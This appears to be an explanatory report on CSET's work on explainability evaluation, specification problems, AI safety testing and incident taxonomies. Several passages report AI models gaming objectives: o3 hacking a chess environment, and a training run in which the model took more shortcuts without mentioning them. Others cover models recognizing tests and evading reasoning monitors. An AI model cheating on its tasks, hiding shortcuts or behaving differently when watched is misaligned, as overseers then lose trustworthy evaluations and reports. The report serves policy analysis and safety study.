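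CSET's summary of the review describes this as a preference for testing correctness over effectiveness. A test of correctness checks whether a system matches its design, such as whether *Alien* really contributed to the recommendation. A test of effectiveness checks whether the system works as intended in the real world, such as whether the explanation helps viewers choose films they enjoy. An explanation can pass the first test and still be useless to the viewer. A law that requires "explainable" systems could achieve little if companies can choose how to prove explainability. The review recommends that policymakers invest in evaluation standards and in people able to judge the evaluations. It also cautions that other fields may differ. A poor film recommendation does little harm, so researchers who study medical systems might have more reason to test explanations on doctors.

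A much larger search at MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests that the problem is general. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the Scopus database. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people. The team read those papers, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had evaluated their method with human participants, or 54 percent of the papers scored and 0.7 percent of the whole collection. The team had expected 30 or 40 percent, according to Suh, whom MIT Lincoln Laboratory quotes.

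The 0.7 percent is almost certainly too low. The team searched for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of test, and did not read the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 percent. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users. That is close to the 19 percent of CSET's papers that contained surveys, and is probably a better estimate than 0.7 percent.

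The quality of the tests is a separate worry. Many teams recruited college students to evaluate tools meant for pilots, doctors or security experts. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and in many evaluations researchers simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable.

### Three levels of specification

An operator who could interpret a model perfectly would still need to know whether it had the right goal. CSET's December 2021 brief covers this problem, called specification. It begins with the objective function, the formula that scores a model during training. The brief defines this function so that a low value means good performance. For systems that learn from a sequence of actions, designers usually write the objective as a reward to maximize instead.

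The objective is nearly always a proxy. The designer of an image classifier wants it to label any picture correctly, but can only ask for the fewest mistakes on a particular set of labeled pictures. Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels:

- The ideal specification is what the designer really wants. A robot should move a mug across a room within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else.
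- The design specification is what the designer actually builds into the system. It might be a formula that charges the robot 1 point per second, 50 points for coming too close to another object and 100 for leaving the mug in the wrong place.
- The revealed specification is what the robot does in use.

Under that formula, a robot that carries the mug gently in 20 seconds gets 20 points. One that slams it down in the right place after 8 seconds and cracks it gets 8 points, which is the better score because the formula does not penalize breakage.

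Specification gaming occurs when a system meets its stated objective in a way the designer did not want. The brief's best-known example is a boat in a racing video game. The researchers wanted it to race but rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle in a harbor, repeatedly catching fire and never finishing the race. Animals do this too. A dolphin in Mississippi that got fish for bringing trash to its handler began to hide trash and tear off small pieces, which it traded in one at a time.

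Such antics usually come to light before anyone deploys the system. Rudner and Toner think policymakers should worry more about subtle errors that appear slowly or only at scale. Amazon's resume screener is one of their examples:

| Level | Amazon's resume screener |
|---|---|
| Ideal | Give high ratings to strong candidates |
| Design | Give high ratings to resumes like those of people Amazon had hired |
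| Revealed | Give lower ratings to resumes with terms such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain" |

Engineers noticed the pattern only after several months, and it is unclear how much Amazon used the tool. The screener reproduced the gender disparity in Amazon's past hiring, as its design specification implied, and did not exploit a loophole. Rewriting the formula would not have helped much, because the fault lay in the examples used to represent good candidates.

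Social media is a harder case because Rudner and Toner define a system's ideal specification by its designer's wishes. They suggest that a platform's ideal specification is "presumably" to keep users engaged without radicalizing any of them, so a recommendation system that promotes extremist content is misspecified. But if the company cares only about engagement, the same system is working as specified. They acknowledge that a well-specified system can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent.

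### Three ways to convey a goal

The brief describes three methods that avoid writing out the whole goal by hand. Learning from demonstrations trains a system to imitate people, as when a self-driving car learns from records of human driving. It works when people can easily show what they want, but not when the task is too fast, complex or dangerous for a person to perform. The system also copies people's faults, as Amazon's screener did after learning, in effect, from demonstrations of hiring.

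Learning from human feedback needs only people who can recognize a good result. In one experiment, labelers watched pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second model learned to predict their choices by giving each video a score. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers video A to video B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

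A lead of 2 points corresponds to about an 88 percent chance that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring option. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labelers' choices, and the robot then practices to earn a high score. It learned the backflip from hundreds of these comparisons. But the score is a proxy, since it measures what labelers prefer. Labelers who have not read a report may prefer a fluent summary with an error to a clumsy but accurate one.

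Inverse reward design treats the written objective as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete statement of it. Suppose the robot with the mug trained in a laboratory and now finds a cat in its way. Its objective does not mention cats. The robot can brush past the cat in 8 seconds or go around it in 12. The short route loses 8 points if touching a cat does not matter, but 108 if the designer would have deducted 100 points for it. A robot that considers both equally likely expects to lose 58 points on the short route and 12 on the detour, so it goes around. Rudner and Toner report that this uncertainty makes systems more cautious and more inclined to seek correction. But someone has to decide which other objectives the robot should consider, and a robot that is too uncertain will be slow or useless.

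Rudner and Toner conclude that the available methods are either hard to implement or too expensive for many uses, and that no widely applicable test can guarantee that a system will behave as its designer intended. In the meantime, they advise policymakers to ask two questions about any use of machine learning: what objective the designer has specified, and what perverse behavior the system could develop by optimizing for it.

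These questions work well for Amazon's screener. The answer to the first is resemblance to past hires, which raises the question of who those people were. The questions are harder to apply to a model trained on human feedback, because part of its objective is a neural network that no one can read like a formula. The specification problem therefore becomes partly a problem of interpretability.

### General-purpose models and the brief's outlook

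The brief ends by predicting that, until research on conveying complex goals makes significant progress, machine learning "will only be suited to narrow, tightly prescribed settings". General-purpose language models are now in wide use, and developers train them partly with methods the brief discusses. For example, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists human preference data and instructions paired with responses, which serve as demonstrations.

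Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from its initial training on large amounts of data and from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. Later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, seemed to matter less, so human feedback may not be the main source of these properties. The team did not extend the finding to other companies' models and said it might change in later versions of Gemini.

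The brief's prediction about how people would use machine learning was wrong, or progress came sooner than Rudner and Toner expected. Its judgment of what the technology is suited to is more defensible, because specification gaming has continued in far more capable systems. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88 percent of its runs and never won a normal game. The older o1-preview tried to hack it in 36 percent of 123 runs. The testers had asked for a win without saying it had to be fair, much as the boat's designers had asked for points.

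*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. But a model can also learn to cheat without mentioning it, which makes the cheating harder to detect.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses one of Google's own training runs to estimate what happens when training acts directly on this reasoning. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, and the share of the shortcuts the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

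The run was small and was not used in any released model. The model wrote less about hacking, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26 percent more common. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

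In the brief's terms, the ideal is a model that takes fewer shortcuts, but a design specification that puts pressure on the written reasoning can produce a model that only mentions them less. A developer who relied only on the reasoning could have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

Other researchers are trying to measure how training produces unwanted behavior. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for calculating which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let developers correct the cause of a trait such as cheating.

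## Testing, incident records and guidance for organizations

Rudner and Toner's briefs explain why machine learning systems fail, but an organization that is about to use one also needs to know how to check it. The research line on standards, testing and accidents that Toner mentioned to Corr in January 2022 became AI Assessment, under the senior fellow Heather Frase. Frase (2023), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, gave it four aims:

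- study standards, testing procedures, regulation, auditing and certification for AI, and help to develop them
- describe the variety of AI products, tools and data that assessors have to deal with
- find out what further research, infrastructure, tools or money assessment needs
- compare how different countries and sectors assess AI

Frase argues that no single method can assess every AI system, because systems differ in what they do, what they produce and what they are built from. Her examples include a program that diagnoses vehicle problems and one that screens job applicants. A mechanic can check a diagnosis by opening the engine, but an employer has no such check on a screening program, because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed.

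A separate method for every system would not work either. People with no technical training can now build AI products with ready-made software, and they will probably release untested products if that software has no testing tools. Frase therefore wants assessment processes that are scalable, meaning general enough to adapt to many kinds of system but specific enough that the results show how to reduce a risk. It is hard to meet both requirements. "Test the system before use" applies to everything but doesn't identify what to fix. Engineers can learn what to fix by testing whether a car can find the lane markings in snow, but that test is no use to an employer. Frase did not claim to have solved this problem, and thought that mature standards for AI could take decades.

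### Model evaluations and contextual evaluations

In a 2025 explainer, CSET divided safety tests into two kinds. Model safety evaluations examine only a model's outputs, while contextual safety evaluations examine what happens when people use the model or when it affects other systems.

To design either kind, an evaluator starts with a concern, picks an outcome that would make it real, and then finds something to measure. For example, the concern might be that a chatbot could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. One outcome is that the chatbot gives technically sound instructions, which an evaluator can test with biology questions. Another is that it helps an attacker plan, which an evaluator can test by timing people as they write plans with and without it. Both measurements are proxies, since evaluators won't carry out a real attack to see whether the chatbot helps.

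| Method | Kind | What testers do | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Model | Ask the model to perform a particular risky task | Whether users could easily get the same help elsewhere |
| Benchmark | Model | Grade its answers to a fixed set of questions | Whether it had seen the questions in training |
| Red-teaming | Contextual | Try to get past the model's safeguards | Whether other testers would have found more |
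| Uplift study | Contextual | Compare people who do a task with the model and people who do it without | Whether people with other skills would get the same result |

Benchmarks are easy to rerun and make models easy to compare, but developers can train a model to do well on a particular one. In an earlier explainer for CSET, Woodside and Toner (2024) describe a partial defense against benchmark questions leaking into training data by accident. The benchmark's designers put a random string of text, called a canary, beside the questions. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Woodside and Toner add that nobody has established how well this works, and it depends on developers being willing to search.

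Contextual evaluations are closer to real use, but people vary much more than benchmark questions do. CSET gives the example of a study by the research organization RAND, in which teams planned a hypothetical biological attack. Differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect the quality of the plans than access to a language model was. A successful attack would also require much more than a good plan.

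*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a later randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A benchmark could not have shown this, because it can test whether a model gives the right procedure but not whether a beginner who reads the model's advice will handle the equipment correctly.

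The models may still have helped, but by too little for the trial to detect reliably. In a trial with two equal groups of about that size, where around half the participants succeed, the success rates have to differ by roughly 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. The finding also applies only to novices and to models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Contextual evaluations often describe models that are no longer the best available, because a careful trial takes months.

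### Models that recognize tests

All these methods work best if a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Woodside and Toner warned in 2024 that advanced models might learn to tell tests from real use, and compared them to Volkswagen cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. OpenAI has since reported signs of this awareness. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

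Testers usually estimate a model's overall error rate from a random sample of its decisions. This reasoning fails if the model can detect which decisions the tester is watching, although a model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave better because of it. The problem resembles distribution shift, except that the test itself creates the difference. It matters most for tests of what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. On a biology benchmark, for example, a model could hide knowledge it has but cannot fake knowledge it lacks.

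### What counts as AI harm

Records of failures in real use avoid this problem because nobody staged the events. CSET worked on such records with the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that relies mainly on press reports. The database is a voluntary counterpart to the government repository that Arnold and Toner had proposed in "AI Accidents".

CSET's first taxonomy for the AI Incident Database used the same categories as its 2021 briefs. According to the database's *CSETv0* page, annotators attributed 45 incidents to specification, 35 to robustness and 16 to assurance, sometimes choosing more than one cause per incident. They could not identify the cause of another 22 of the roughly 100 incidents they covered, which is unsurprising because press reports seldom contain much technical detail.

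The second taxonomy, *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), starts from the harm instead. It requires four elements: an entity, such as a person, a company or the environment; a harm that the entity suffered or could suffer; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behavior. The system need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if it had been absent or had behaved differently.

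Two accidents show how the link between AI and harm works. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its AI had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognized the victim late, so this was an AI harm. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI did not contribute to the crash, so this was not an AI harm.

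Hoffmann and Frase also distinguish harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred. If a self-driving car fails to detect a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the crossing is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could injure someone later.

Annotators agreed more easily on physical and financial harms than on intangible ones. In one case, a Scottish soccer club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment for the fans, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

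Two annotators independently classified each incident, and many did not meet CSET's definition. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show that 59 of 82 incidents in information and communication met it, but only 6 of 15 in education did. According to its project notes, CSET applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Other researchers still use the taxonomy. For example, the severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on it.

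### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used the incidents to study how harm comes about. She looked at the chain of events between a system's deployment and the harm in more than 200 cases, and found six recurring patterns:

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that create fake nude images of real people |
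| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to a harmful purpose | Criminals using ChatGPT to write malware |
| Attack | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Prompts that get a chatbot to explain how to commit crimes |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | An Arkansas program that miscalculated home care hours for over 19 percent of beneficiaries |
| Failure of human oversight | The people in charge do not catch or correct the system | Drivers who stop watching the road when driver assistance is on |
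| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does damage in its setting | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff erratic hours |

Integration harm does not fit clearly into the 2021 categories. Starbucks wanted software that matched staffing to customer traffic and got it, so the system met its specification by Rudner and Toner's definition. Testing the software for errors would not have helped the staff, but asking them about it beforehand might have. Hoffmann recommends that organizations consult affected people before they adopt a system.

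She then checked the six mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure contributed to 89 of them. In 48 cases she could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders could not see which model someone had used. The distinction matters because a government can ban an app built to do harm, but banning a general-purpose chatbot that some users abuse makes little sense.

A British case shows how the two schemes fit together. Immigrants to the United Kingdom had to pass an English test run by ETS. To catch people who took the test for others, ETS used voice recognition software that looked for the same voice on several recordings. Over three years, the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a flagged test invalid, and they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then canceled thousands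 of visas and began deportations.

The case can be classified in five steps:

1. **Entity.** The test-takers are the people harmed.
2. **Harm.** They lost their visas, so this is a harm event and not only a risk. It fits best under harm to civil liberties and rights, which is intangible. Anyone who lost a job as a result also suffered a financial loss, which is tangible.
3. **AI system.** Voice recognition counts as AI under almost any definition.
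4. **Direct link.** Reviewers judged the tests that the software flagged, and the government acted on their list. Without the flags, it would not have canceled visas on this scale.
5. **Mechanism.** Nobody designed, misused or attacked the software to hurt immigrants. Integration harm does not fit either, because the software did not work properly. That leaves AI failure and failure of human oversight, and both apply.

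Hoffmann uses the case to illustrate failed oversight. She suggests that reviewers trusted the machine too much and anchored their judgments on its output, which was almost worthless. Even if half of all the recordings were fraudulent and the software caught every one, only 50 of every 97 recordings it flagged, or about 52 percent, would be fraudulent. A reviewer who picked recordings at random would do nearly as well. Reviewers could not notice this by listening to one recording at a time, but anyone who had looked at the share of all recordings that the software flagged would have seen that something was wrong.

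### What incident records cannot show

The AI Incident Database is good evidence that a kind of failure happens, but not of how often it happens. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) describes the entries as publicly documented allegations, which the editors do not independently judge. It warns researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates without knowing how much people use each system.

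Suppose the database lists 40 incidents for one chatbot and 10 for another. If people have had 400 million conversations with the first and 10 million with the second, the first has one incident per 10 million conversations and the second has one per million. The chatbot with fewer entries therefore fails ten times as often, assuming journalists are equally likely to report incidents involving either one.

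That assumption is doubtful. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, famous companies and spectacular events, and to miss much of what happens inside private organizations. In March 2023, more than 99 percent of its reports were in English, according to Hoffmann and Frase. Some harms, such as students gradually learning less because they rely on AI, never appear as separate events.

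Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Booth (2026) reports in *TIME* that AI-related incidents in the database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 surpassed the 2024 total. The rise could be due to more dangerous systems, wider use or more attention from journalists.

The gap also weakens Hoffmann's conclusion that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities. Her cases show that simple, single-purpose systems can do serious damage, which rules aimed only at the largest models would miss. But nobody knows how many systems of each kind are in use, so her cases can't establish how strong the correlation is.

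Companies hold much of the missing information. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found no concerted US policy effort to record AI incidents, and Hoffmann wants lawmakers to make reporting mandatory. Mandatory reports could help classify many of the 48 cases she could not. Researchers could use them to calculate failure rates only if companies also had to report how much people use their systems.

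### From 7,741 recommendations to 258

*Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) condenses 7,741 recommendations for organizations into 258, using quantitative and qualitative methods. The originals came from 52 documents by governments, standards bodies, companies and other groups. Many overlapped and some conflicted. The condensed recommendations fall into 34 topic areas, which cover governance, safety, security, privacy, and detecting and responding to incidents. Each has an "AI score", which helps readers see where new AI advice overlaps with what organizations already do, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Harmonizing AI Guidance"*.

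The framework gives goals but few instructions. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) turned its recommendations into steps by splitting each one into pairs of an action and a subject. For example, a recommendation that an organization articulate its mission, develop a strategy, and align its IT initiatives and systems with its goals becomes four pairs: "articulate mission", "develop strategy", "align IT initiatives" and "align systems". The 258 recommendations produced 814 pairs, and grouping similar ones left 232 steps. The guide arranges the steps by stage of adoption, names the teams likely to do each step, and draws on more than 1,200 papers, reports and tools that explain how to carry them out.

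The "Test" stage comes just before the decision to deploy. It covers the organization as well as the software:

- **People and plans.** Rehearse the response to an incident, and check whether employees have the AI skills they need.
- **Infrastructure.** Try to break into the organization's own network, and practice restoring systems from backups.
- **Data and model.** Look for bias in the training data, and measure the model's capabilities, reliability and fairness.
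- **Whole system.** Run both model and contextual safety evaluations, attack the system as an adversary would, and study how real users work with it.

Crichton and colleagues advise organizations to repeat the tests at regular intervals after deployment. They also recommend testing whether people can interpret the model, and they link to CSET's review of how researchers evaluate explanations.

These steps could have helped ETS. The guide calls for checking a system's reliability in realistic settings, and a trial on recordings of known speakers would probably have exposed the false matches. It also calls for measuring how operators use the system, which might have shown that reviewers were deferring to the software. But the guide sets no pass marks and lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, so a careless one could complete every test and still deploy a bad system.

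Another weakness of the method is that merging 52 documents shows which practices experts commonly recommend, but not which ones prevent failures. CSET suggests that organizations prioritize the practices that stand out most across the documents, but experts can recommend a practice often because it is easy to write down.

Crichton and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They stopped collecting resources in late 2025, and the technology keeps changing. The guide puts more weight on generative AI than on other machine learning. It is not tailored to any sector, so a hospital and a bank get the same steps, and they write that "the one-size-fits-all problem remains". Frase had named that problem in the title of her agenda three years earlier. By her test of a scalable process, the guide is general enough, but much of the specific help is in the resources it links to. CSET plans to adapt the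 guidance to particular uses in a third phase.

The people doing this work have changed. In mid-2026, CSET's *Assessment* page listed Mia Hoffmann, now a non-resident fellow, and the research analyst Mina Narayanan, who co-wrote the review of explanations. It did not list Frase. Kyle Crichton, Abhiram Reddy and Jessica Ji wrote the 2026 guide. Narayanan and Ji wrote the newest report on the page with two colleagues in November 2025. It examines the assumptions behind five proposals for governing AI.
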